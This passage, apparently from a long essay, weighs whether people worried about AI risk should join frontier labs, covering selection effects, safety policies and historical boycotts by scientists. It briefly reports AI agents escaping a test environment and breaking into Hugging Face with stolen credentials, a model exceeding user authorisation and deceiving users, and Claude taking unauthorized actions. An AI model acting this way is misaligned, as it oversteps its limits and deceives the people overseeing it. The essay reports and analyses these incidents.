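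The answer also depends on whether we ask about one person or the whole group. To take an invented example, suppose that OpenAI's safety-minded researchers help it release a chatbot in January. Without them, Anthropic's would have led to a similar release three months later, and without either group, DeepMind's would have done so six months after January. Without any of the three, a company that employs nobody who worries about AI would have released one 18 months after January. OpenAI's researchers can truthfully say that they sped up the release by only three months, and those at the other two labs can say that they made no difference, even though all of them together sped it up by 18 months.

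Ngo argues that, in reality, people at each lab told themselves someone else would do the work if they didn't, when that person was often another safety researcher with the same excuse. In the example, a request that persuaded all three groups would delay the chatbot six times as long as one that persuaded only OpenAI's group.

It isn't always clear who counts as a safety researcher. According to Christiano, Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and he thinks Schulman would have made something equally good even if nobody had worked on RLHF for the sake of safety. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would mainly help OpenAI make money. Christiano doubted this because Schulman liked making useful things. Schulman co-wrote an early paper on AI safety, but he was mainly a specialist in reinforcement learning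 and pioneered the algorithm that OpenAI used in the third step of RLHF. Safety researchers' share of ChatGPT is very large if he counts as one of them, but much of it would have happened anyway if he counts as an ordinary AI researcher with some sympathy for safety.

Safety-minded researchers probably sped up scaling less than they sped up RLHF. Other leaders at OpenAI and people at Google also wanted larger models, so both companies would probably have built them within a year or two anyway. Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF at all three labs. Without it, companies could still have trained a worse chatbot by imitation, which people might have liked, and Google already had chatbots without RLHF. It seems most plausible that the work on scaling and RLHF together sped up dangerous AI, as opposed to the first good chatbots, by between a few weeks and several months. One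 of Ngo's critics put the upper limit for the whole safety community at two to four years, but that would require companies to have otherwise ignored language models for a surprisingly long time.

Some safety researchers did hold back from work that could speed up AI, and they gained little by it. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, told Ngo that in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models better at acting on their own. Because these seemed like easy gains in capabilities, the group didn't write them up and carried on with theory. For the next couple of years it had trouble raising money and keeping its staff. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued those ideas, its members might have become richer and better known. Irving eventually left the labs for a government institute, and wrote that he had found the arguments for safety work that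 also speeds up AI "uneasy to live in day to day", though he thought they were often correct.

If the graduate takes the safety job, she is unlikely to have nearly as much effect as Christiano or Irving did, because she would be joining a large field whose methods every company already uses. Her choice of project could still matter. One reader of Ngo's essay suggested working on the problems that companies have no commercial reason to notice, and leaving them to solve the ones that stop them from selling their products, since they will do that anyway. But Marks thinks that researchers who avoid every question that might also improve capabilities find it hard to do good science.

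## What is lost when cautious people stay out of the labs?

If the graduate turns down the job training larger models because she fears AI, whoever takes it instead probably fears AI less. One such swap hardly changes a lab, but asking people to stay out because AI is dangerous mostly persuades those who already fear it. If many of them stay out, the labs' remaining staff will be less worried on average. This is the selection argument, which 307th's *I Would Have Solved Alignment* states most fully.

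### 307th's case and Byrnes's reply

In 2023, 307th expected that the people who built the first AGI would take the danger very seriously and act with the utmost caution. 307th thought that if all such people left OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, someone less careful would build it.

The labs also pay for a lot of alignment research. 307th wrote that there were already more qualified people than alignment jobs, so the field would shrink if less worried managers cut the labs' alignment jobs. The researchers who remained would have less computing power, less practical knowledge of how developers train models, and worse access to the newest systems. The people building those systems would also be less interested in reading the researchers' work.

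Governments would hear fewer warnings from people they trust. 307th pointed out that people outside the AI safety community just call capabilities research "AI research". If everyone who feared AI stayed out of it, the expert consensus would be that there was nothing to fear, and any proposal for a government pause would fail. As evidence, 307th cited a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and asked why the organisers had put prominent AI researchers, not Yudkowsky, at the top of the list of signatories.

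The delay gained in return is small. In another discussion, 307th guessed that AI would progress 5 to 10 percent more slowly if the most worried fifth of capabilities researchers moved into alignment. The assumptions behind the earlier four-day estimate also give about 5 percent, if nobody replaces the researchers who leave. 307th thought this was a bad trade, because the remaining researchers would have got used to ignoring alignment by the time it mattered most.

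Steven Byrnes replied that most of these costs were real but that other considerations could outweigh them. He doubted that alignment researchers need to work with the newest models, or that the labs were as careful as 307th believed. He also noted that experts strongly disagree about whether even the utmost caution would be enough.

They disagreed most about what a worried person should do. 307th thought most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about whether their work sped up AI. Byrnes called this a really bad plan, because some choices speed AI up a lot for a tiny gain in safety, and people who ignore speed won't notice which ones. He wanted people to judge each job separately and keep checking after taking it. Someone who joined OpenAI to argue for safety, for example, should later ask what she was actually working on, whether she was making those arguments, and whether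 her colleagues were changing her mind in ways she wouldn't endorse.

The argument about access is weaker now than it was in 2023. METR investigated OpenAI's agents and assessed Anthropic's research from outside both companies, so some people can study current systems without working for a lab. But they need the lab's permission, and the lab can redact what they publish, as Anthropic did.

### A lab that loses 50 worried people

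Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 worry that AI could kill everyone. Fifty of the 200 leave, and the lab replaces them with people who don't worry. The table uses the same assumptions as before, that λ is 0.5 and that half of progress comes from algorithms:

| What happens to the 50 posts | Worried share afterwards | Research labour lost | Lab's progress slows by |
|---|---|---|---|
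| The lab fills them all with equally good people | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| The lab fills them all with people 80% as productive | 15% | 1% | 0.25% |
| A third stay empty, and equally good people fill the rest | 15.3% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| They all stay empty | 15.8% | 5% | 1.25% |

The share of staff who are worried falls by a fifth to a quarter in every row, but the lab never slows by much more than 1 percent. If a fifth of the replacements were worried too, as in the original workforce, the share would fall a little less, to 16 percent.

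If every lab lost people as in the second row and dangerous AI was four years away, the departures would delay it by a little under four days. The people who left would have done better to stay if staying would have reduced the risk more than that delay did.

How much is lost when worried people stay out of a lab depends on the jobs they would have done there, not just on how many of them there are. A worried researcher who trains stronger models and never influences a safety decision may do nothing to offset the danger that work adds. A few others may matter a great deal. Suppose that 20 of a lab's 1,000 people test models before release, and that 15 of those 20 are worried. If five of the 15 leave and unworried people replace them, the worried share of the whole lab falls by only half a percentage point, but the worried share of the testing team falls from 75 to 50 percent.

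The example also assumes that people never change their minds after they are hired. Samuel Marks has said that Anthropic's more senior employees are more concerned. That may be because some of them became worried on the job, or because worried people stay longer or win more promotions.

### Do insiders change what labs do?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done.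 Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) adds that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception.

This is good evidence that safety staff can stop a release, because OpenAI cancelled a product launch while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is weaker evidence that the cancellation depended on fear of catastrophe. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so a lab with no worried employees might also have cancelled the release if somebody had run the tests and believed the results. The cancelled release was also only an update, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

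OpenAI had already slowed some of its work that summer. In July its agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve security and monitoring, and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the largest on August 28. It had separately delayed Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

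It isn't clear how much credit worried employees deserve for these delays. The break-in would have alarmed most managers, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account who argued for the pause. Still, someone had to decide when security was good enough to start again, and a less worried team might have set a lower standard.

OpenAI's formal rules give only a few people a say in these decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. That committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). An ordinary researcher can influence the outcome mainly by producing evidence that these people find hard to dismiss.

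People inside a lab can also write its safety rules. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which specified stricter safeguards for models that reached certain levels of ability. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy an "internal forcing function", because it made safeguards a condition of launching new models. To comply, the company built filters that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. By May 2025 it was using the full set of safeguards for the relevant models.

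OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the idea within months, adopting broadly similar policies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, and add that laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these policies. Anthropic is a biased judge of its own success, and governments might have required something similar anyway. But this is probably the best example of worried insiders changing what a whole industry does, and most of the 50 people in the example could not have done it in their own jobs.

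### Anthropic's dropped pledge

The same policy is also strong evidence against the selection argument. Its original version committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if it could not have the necessary safeguards ready in time. Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's main argument was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on, it said, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also expected to need some safeguards that no single company could provide. For example, it cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that security good enough to keep out the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. Anthropic had also struggled to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. The models passed most of its quick tests of biological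 knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high.

Williams and Freund also say that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not noticing danger. If the company declared that a model had reached a threshold, it might have to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards, so it had a reason to decide that the model fell just short.

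The pledge had always had exceptions. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny.

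The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and adds regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. But Anthropic sets most of its own goals and grades its own progress towards them. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic replaced that requirement with a later threshold, a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one, and at that point it only recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument of this kind.

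The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, urged Anthropic to reverse the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word. He added that many now expected it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans.

Anthropic made this change even though it had no shortage of worried people. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, had headed Open Philanthropy, an early funder of AI safety research. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, he acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although the company had always been able to revise the policy. He has also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president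 and has a financial interest in the company through her.

So a worried insider had great influence over Anthropic's policy and used it to remove a pledge to stop. He may have been right to. But if more worried staff always made a lab more willing to halt, Anthropic should have been the last to give up its pledge. The events of August also count against that idea. Coxon had moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious than OpenAI. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. OpenAI had just suffered the Hugging Face incident and may simply have had more to fix. But what had gone wrong and what competitors were doing seem to have mattered more that month than how worried the average employee was.

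### The October dismissals

Eleven days after confirming that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

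The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it didn't say what information the researchers had mishandled.

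Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company guarding against the theft of its models has good reasons to control what employees share, and people who have just lost their jobs have reasons to say they were fired for their principles. But the dismissals could affect other staff whatever the reason for them. The three wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about the case had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three were dismissed for may avoid outside evaluators altogether.

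OpenAI's conduct in those two weeks may be consistent. The company may accept criticism that reaches management through its own tests but punish staff who take information elsewhere without permission. If so, insiders can stop a model that fails the company's tests, but they would have much more trouble telling the public that the tests were too easy.

### Does working at a lab change people's judgement?

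A lab may rarely need to fire people to silence them. Critics argue that pay, loyalty and ambition already make most employees less willing to object. Rogero thinks a lab should be judged by whether it can notice that its efforts are failing and stop building larger models until it understands them better. He thinks every major lab fails this test, and he warns engineers that if they join one, they will probably fail it too.

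Pay is one of these pressures. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* objects that nearly all AI company staff, including those who judge whether models are safe, receive much of their pay in shares. Suppose an evaluator holds $3 million of stock, twice OpenAI's average award for 2025, and failing a model would lower the company's value by 2 percent. An honest report would cost her $60,000. Paying her in cash would remove that conflict, although she could still fear for her salary or next promotion.

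Other pressures are harder to remove because they are also the attractions of the job. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay about safety jobs at frontier labs, recommends these jobs partly for the thoughtful colleagues, skills, prestige and high pay. It adds that savings let people take more risks later in their careers and fund other work on important problems. But somebody who joins for these benefits would have to give up most of them to leave.

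The behaviour of Anthropic's staff gives some support to both sides. Evan Hubinger still warns publicly that AI could kill everyone, so working there hasn't changed his mind about the danger or made him afraid to speak, and Coxon gave up his equity to leave. But both are unusually outspoken, and the critics' claim is about colleagues who don't speak publicly. A job can also change what people are willing to do about their beliefs without changing the beliefs themselves. Hubinger may have stayed because he thinks he can do the most good there, but someone influenced by money and friendship would believe the same about himself.

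To measure whether working at a lab changes people's views, researchers would need to ask people what they thought before they joined and again a few years later, and compare them with people who had turned down similar offers. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a lab changes its employees' minds or hires people who already agree with it.

Some critics think cautious people do harm at a lab even if it never changes them. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against safety jobs at the labs too. Its author would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join, and wants everyone in AI safety to stop endorsing the labs. This preference reverses the selection argument, since talented idealists make a lab both more capable and more respectable. A company full of obviously careless people might face regulation sooner, but it might also cause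 a disaster first. The author's preference makes sense only if the regulation is more likely to come before the disaster.

### Which jobs the argument covers

The selection argument is strongest for people who test models, protect them from theft or write the policies that decide when a lab may release them. They have some power over important decisions, and replacing them with less worried people could make the tests easier or the rules weaker. They usually speed up AI less than people who train models, although some safety work, such as RLHF, speeds it up a great deal. 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction in its advice, and Soares exempts alignment researchers from his request.

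If people followed Soares's request exactly, most of the safety jobs would therefore stay filled. The argument counts more heavily against requests like Bengio's, because he asks people who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies whether or not they train models. But even a narrow request could reduce safety work if friends start to disapprove of anyone who works at OpenAI, because some of the people who stay away would have tested its next model.

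If someone's daily work is training stronger models, the argument has to rely on her influence outside that work. She could talk to colleagues, report a danger she notices, or eventually become senior enough to take part in decisions. Staff who threaten to leave together may also have far more power than any of them alone. But all this is uncertain, while she contributes to capabilities from her first week.

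She could also become a credible witness. Coxon's posts drew so much attention partly because he had done the work he was warning about, and someone who turns down a job can't later resign from it. However, most employees never resign in public, and those who join intending to do so have to spend years making AI more powerful first. The public already has plenty of witnesses, so one more junior researcher would add little. Even Dario Amodei signed the July staff letter, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Bengio became one of the best-known people to warn about AI while working mainly at a university.

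If the graduate takes the job training larger models, she will raise the share of worried staff at a 1,000-person lab by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and she probably won't take part in deciding whether to release the models. Refusing a job on the same lab's testing team could do more harm than good, provided that managers act on the team's findings and that she would be willing to report a result that cost her money.

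## Have scientists slowed a technology by refusing together?

One graduate's refusal to work at a lab makes little difference to it, but a few hundred researchers refusing together could have a much larger effect. Scientists in other fields have tried this several times since 1939. Sometimes the work stopped for a while, and sometimes other people carried on with it.

### What changes when people refuse together

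The formula for the lasting share assumes that a lab can still hire its usual replacements. In the earlier example, with *s* at 1 and *d* at 0.5, a third of the withdrawal lasts. If half of the potential replacements have made the same promise, a pay rise attracts about half as many people, *s* falls to 0.5, and half of the withdrawal lasts. If nine in ten have promised, *s* is 0.1 and the lasting share is 83 percent.

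Large withdrawals also slow a lab more per person who leaves. If λ is 0.5, losing 1 percent of researchers reduces the rate of new algorithmic improvements by about 0.5 percent. Losing 90 percent reduces it by 68 percent, compared with the 45 percent it would be if each departure had the same effect.

A joint refusal is also better evidence of danger than one person's resignation. One person might resign because of a bad manager, but when most of the people who understand a technology decline to build it, outsiders have reason to worry. Their worry can lead to rules, which matter because a voluntary refusal binds only the people who agree with it, and few groups can keep one up for long.

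Refusing together is hard to start. In Grace's game, a developer does worst by refraining while the other builds, so everyone would rather somebody else went first. One solution is a conditional pledge that takes effect only when, say, 60 percent of a lab's researchers have signed, so that nobody has to give up a job alone.

### Uranium research, 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium atoms can split. Szilard then asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish experiments showing whether a chain reaction was possible. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976).

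Enrico Fermi, who was doing such experiments at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to wait. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris doubted that the agreement would hold and did not wait. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each splitting atom releases three or four neutrons, which could split more atoms. The Americans released their results too. Within days of the French article, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of a new explosive. Although only a few teams in the world were doing this work, one team's decision to publish was enough to end the secrecy.

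The second attempt went better. By the summer of 1940 France had fallen, and American journals began sending uranium papers to a committee of physicists, who asked authors to withhold anything dangerous. Grace describes an arrangement of this kind, in which a journal records who made a discovery first and releases the details later. This eased the fear of losing credit, one of the main reasons to publish. For example, a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton, which suggested that ordinary uranium could be turned into a new material for bombs, did not appear until 1946.

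It is hard to say how much this secrecy slowed Germany. The likeliest cause of any delay was Szilard persuading Fermi to withhold his measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded from an impure sample that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's result might have corrected the mistake. But some historians think German officials knew about the impurities and chose heavy water because purifying graphite seemed too expensive. Withholding Turner's paper probably achieved little, since Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had a similar idea in Berlin that same summer. The secrecy also drew the attention of the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

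Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler, but he never tried to stop everyone from building it. When he no longer thought silence would be enough, he helped build one. In the summer of 1939 he and Eugene Wigner visited Albert Einstein, who signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for the first experiments. In December 1942 Szilard and Fermi's reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

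He reasoned much like the founders of AI labs who feared whoever was ahead, and he had better grounds for it. But the threat that justified the project disappeared before the work was finished. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience. In July 1945, when the army already had nearly everything it needed from the scientists, Szilard and 69 others petitioned against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms.

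### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. A colleague objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would use bacteria to copy DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biology, to draw up rules. By Berg's account, scientists around the world kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met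 at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the NIH issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded.

Eleven signers achieved more here than thousands did in some later cases. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the method, so the signers were giving up experiments they could have done first. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most depended on public funders who could make a request a condition of a grant. The signers also asked only for a pause of some months in a few experiments, while most of the field continued.

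The pause therefore slowed recombinant DNA only slightly. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their partners had made human insulin in bacteria. The fears turned out to be exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. James Watson, another signer, later regretted taking part.

The letter also alarmed people outside biology, and the scientists who had asked for a narrow pause could not control how far the public response went. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months, and it later passed its own law.

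In *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008), Berg argued that scientists in publicly funded institutions who want to repeat this success must act early, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate the research. Frontier AI has passed that point. Like biology in 1974, it depends on a small number of people, but most of them work for companies that have committed billions of dollars to the next model.

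### Refusing missile-defence money

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, in March 1983. Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept money from the initiative. They called the programme "ill-conceived and dangerous" and said that reliably defending the whole population was not technically feasible.

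By May 1986 about 6,500 people had signed, including about 3,700 professors and senior researchers. More than half of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments signed. Few requests to stay out of AI have had nearly as much support.

The programme's budget still doubled, from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to about $2.8 billion in 1986, and was between $3 billion and $4 billion a year for the rest of the decade. Most of the money went to weapons laboratories and defence contractors, where most staff had not signed. Officials said they had more university proposals than they could fund.

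Many of the signers would never have applied for the money they refused, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of the labour withdrawn. The same would be true of a pledge against AI capabilities work signed mainly by philosophers and safety researchers. The boycott may have worked better as a signal. Congress regularly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, and the physicists helped to persuade it that the technology was doubtful. But a detailed 1987 report by the American Physical Society made the technical case much more fully, budget deficits gave Congress a separate reason to save money, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the programme's purpose, so it is hard to attribute any part of the outcome to the pledge alone.

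### Editing human embryos

In early 2015, as rumours spread that a Chinese team had edited the genes of human embryos, two groups of scientists published appeals in *Nature* and *Science* against using the technique to make babies. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to make babies this way until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. They did not call for a halt to laboratory research.

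He Jiankui, a physicist turned biologist, had heard all this before he announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child followed. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. No one was watching for violations of the boycott, so it could not stop a determined researcher with his own money.

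Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. Earlier that year, in March, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg and two pioneers of gene editing, called for countries to adopt a temporary moratorium on edited babies. China, which had previously had only guidelines without serious penalties, made the practice a crime in 2021. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found policies on the subject in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

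For several years after He's arrest no one else announced such a birth, although the tools were cheap and thousands of laboratories could use them. Grace counts this as a case of countries holding back from a valuable technology without a treaty. However, many of the laws were older than the gene-editing tools, and demand was weak. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. A doctor who edits an embryo therefore takes a large legal risk to offer something few patients need, whereas an AI developer who goes ahead when others refuse might earn billions. Investors have also begun to take an interest in embryo editing. In 2025 the start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to research whether it could be safe.

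The value of collective restraint also depends on how much harm one violator can do. He Jiankui harmed three children at most, so everyone else's restraint still mattered. If a single developer could build an AI that escapes human control, restraint by 99 others might only postpone the disaster.

### Staff at AI companies

AI researchers have advantages over the physicists who boycotted missile defence, because they already do the work and their employers struggle to replace them. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that this makes them perhaps the most powerful workforce in modern history. One technologist told the author that about 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He suggests that researchers organise, for instance by asking for a seat on the board, but concedes that leaders control the budgets and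 that others replace those who resign.

Some of Google's staff had tried something like this in 2018, when the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of its more than 80,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

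Five percent of Google's staff, most of whom had never worked on Maven, changed the company's policy. Public embarrassment and the fear of losing more engineers probably mattered more than losing the labour of the dozen who left, and the contract was small enough for Google to give up easily. The refusal hardly slowed the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors and in 2024 awarded Palantir a contract for it worth up to $480 million. Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

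OpenAI's employees had far more support in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal. This is the clearest example here of what a joint threat can do, because OpenAI could not have replaced over 90 percent of its staff at any salary.

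However, the employees risked unusually little by signing. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so none faced unemployment, and a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion depended on the company surviving. If they had carried out their threat, they would have resumed capabilities work at Microsoft, so the work would not have slowed for long. Employees who wanted to stop training a dangerous model would have the same power over their managers, but using it would threaten the value of their own shares, and no rival would pay them for not doing the work.

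On July 28, 2026, AI staff released their largest joint statement so far, asking the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Stan reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that the first signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The version on the signers' website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 employees of frontier companies.

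They asked for the option to slow down later, without refusing anything or, as Stan points out, asking anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition stops each company and country from slowing by itself. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a personal comment that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The letter may still have been useful preparation for a refusal. John Schulman wrote that he signed because it helped to establish common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. When a worry is common knowledge, each person has it, knows that the others have it, and knows that they know he has it. In a situation like Grace's game, that knowledge could lead people to hold back rather than build. But the signatures don't show how many people would actually refuse to do the work. According to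 the earlier table, if 100 signers permanently left a capabilities field of 1,000, the delay would be 37 days with no replacements and 12 days if a third of the loss lasted.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training within weeks of the letter, and according to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw this as a direct result. Roon, a popular commentator on AI, called it a possible success story, but hoped that next time companies would act before any "absurd loss of control events". Such events are the other possible explanation for the pauses, since OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had also taken real-world actions against instructions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it tests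 models. The companies would have had good reason to do this even without the letter. The letter may have made it easier for managers to admit to a pause, or to expect that a competitor would pause too.

Its effect on the government is also doubtful. On the day Coxon announced his resignation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The article also quotes New York legislator Alex Bores, who complained that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. A letter that chief executives are happy to sign puts less pressure on them than the Maven letter put on Google.

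### Choosing as if for many people

The graduate could wait for someone to organise a refusal or act as though she were already part of one. In *What just happened?*, Ngo advises people like her to assume they are choosing on behalf of a much wider group.

He gives several reasons. People copy one another, either because they trust someone's judgement or because her choice makes the same choice more acceptable. Each decision also helps set the norms of the field. Someone who is right about AI risk is also likely to be right about other things, so her work may matter more than she thinks. Underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it, because people make that mistake when their choice matters most. Similar people who reason in similar ways also tend to reach the same decision, even if they never meet. Many people also think it is wrong to do what they would not want everyone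 in their position to do.

Ngo thinks that someone who followed this rule would be much less likely to justify racing by saying "we're the good guys", or to join a harmful organisation to limit the damage. He compares people who calculate their individual effect to investors who recognise a bubble but each plan to sell just before it bursts, and who together make the bubble bigger.

Choosing for 50 people does not always change the answer, however. If each person who refuses gives up a career and delays AI by nine hours, 50 people give up 50 careers and delay it by about 19 days, so the delay per career is the same. The rule matters when the group's effect differs from the sum of its members' effects. Under the rule, each lab's safety researchers in the earlier chatbot example would consider the 18 months by which all three groups together sped up the release, not just their own small share.

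The same reasoning can also favour staying. One cautious person who leaves a lab's testing team may do little harm, but if all 15 cautious people in a team of 20 leave, the lab may stop finding problems. Someone deciding on behalf of the whole team should take that into account. Ngo admits that his rule is blunt, especially for people in unusual positions, but he would rather they applied it too often than too rarely.

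The main objection is that the rule requires sacrifices that most people can't keep making. Jan Kulveit, whose group held back ideas for making language models more capable, told Ngo that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about it. Kulveit pointed out that a more farsighted Kokotajlo would never have joined, so hardly anyone would have listened to him.

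Another researcher replied that he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but would much rather not die. Kulveit accepted that some people can think this way, and estimated that he knew tens of them. But he thought most people's beliefs gradually shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, so they don't knowingly endanger the world for money, and being intelligent only helps them find better excuses. He would therefore rather change the incentives than rely on self-sacrifice. Ngo answered that he was mainly trying to reach a few potential leaders, whose example would make it easier for others.

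Kulveit's objection weakens some of Ngo's reasons more than others. If few people will follow the rule, the graduate isn't deciding for many people, and her refusal won't lead many others to refuse. She might still want to refuse for moral reasons. An organised pledge would rely less on her imagining a group, since she could count the signatures. Donors could also pay part of the salary that signers gave up.

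### How much delay does one lab's restraint buy?

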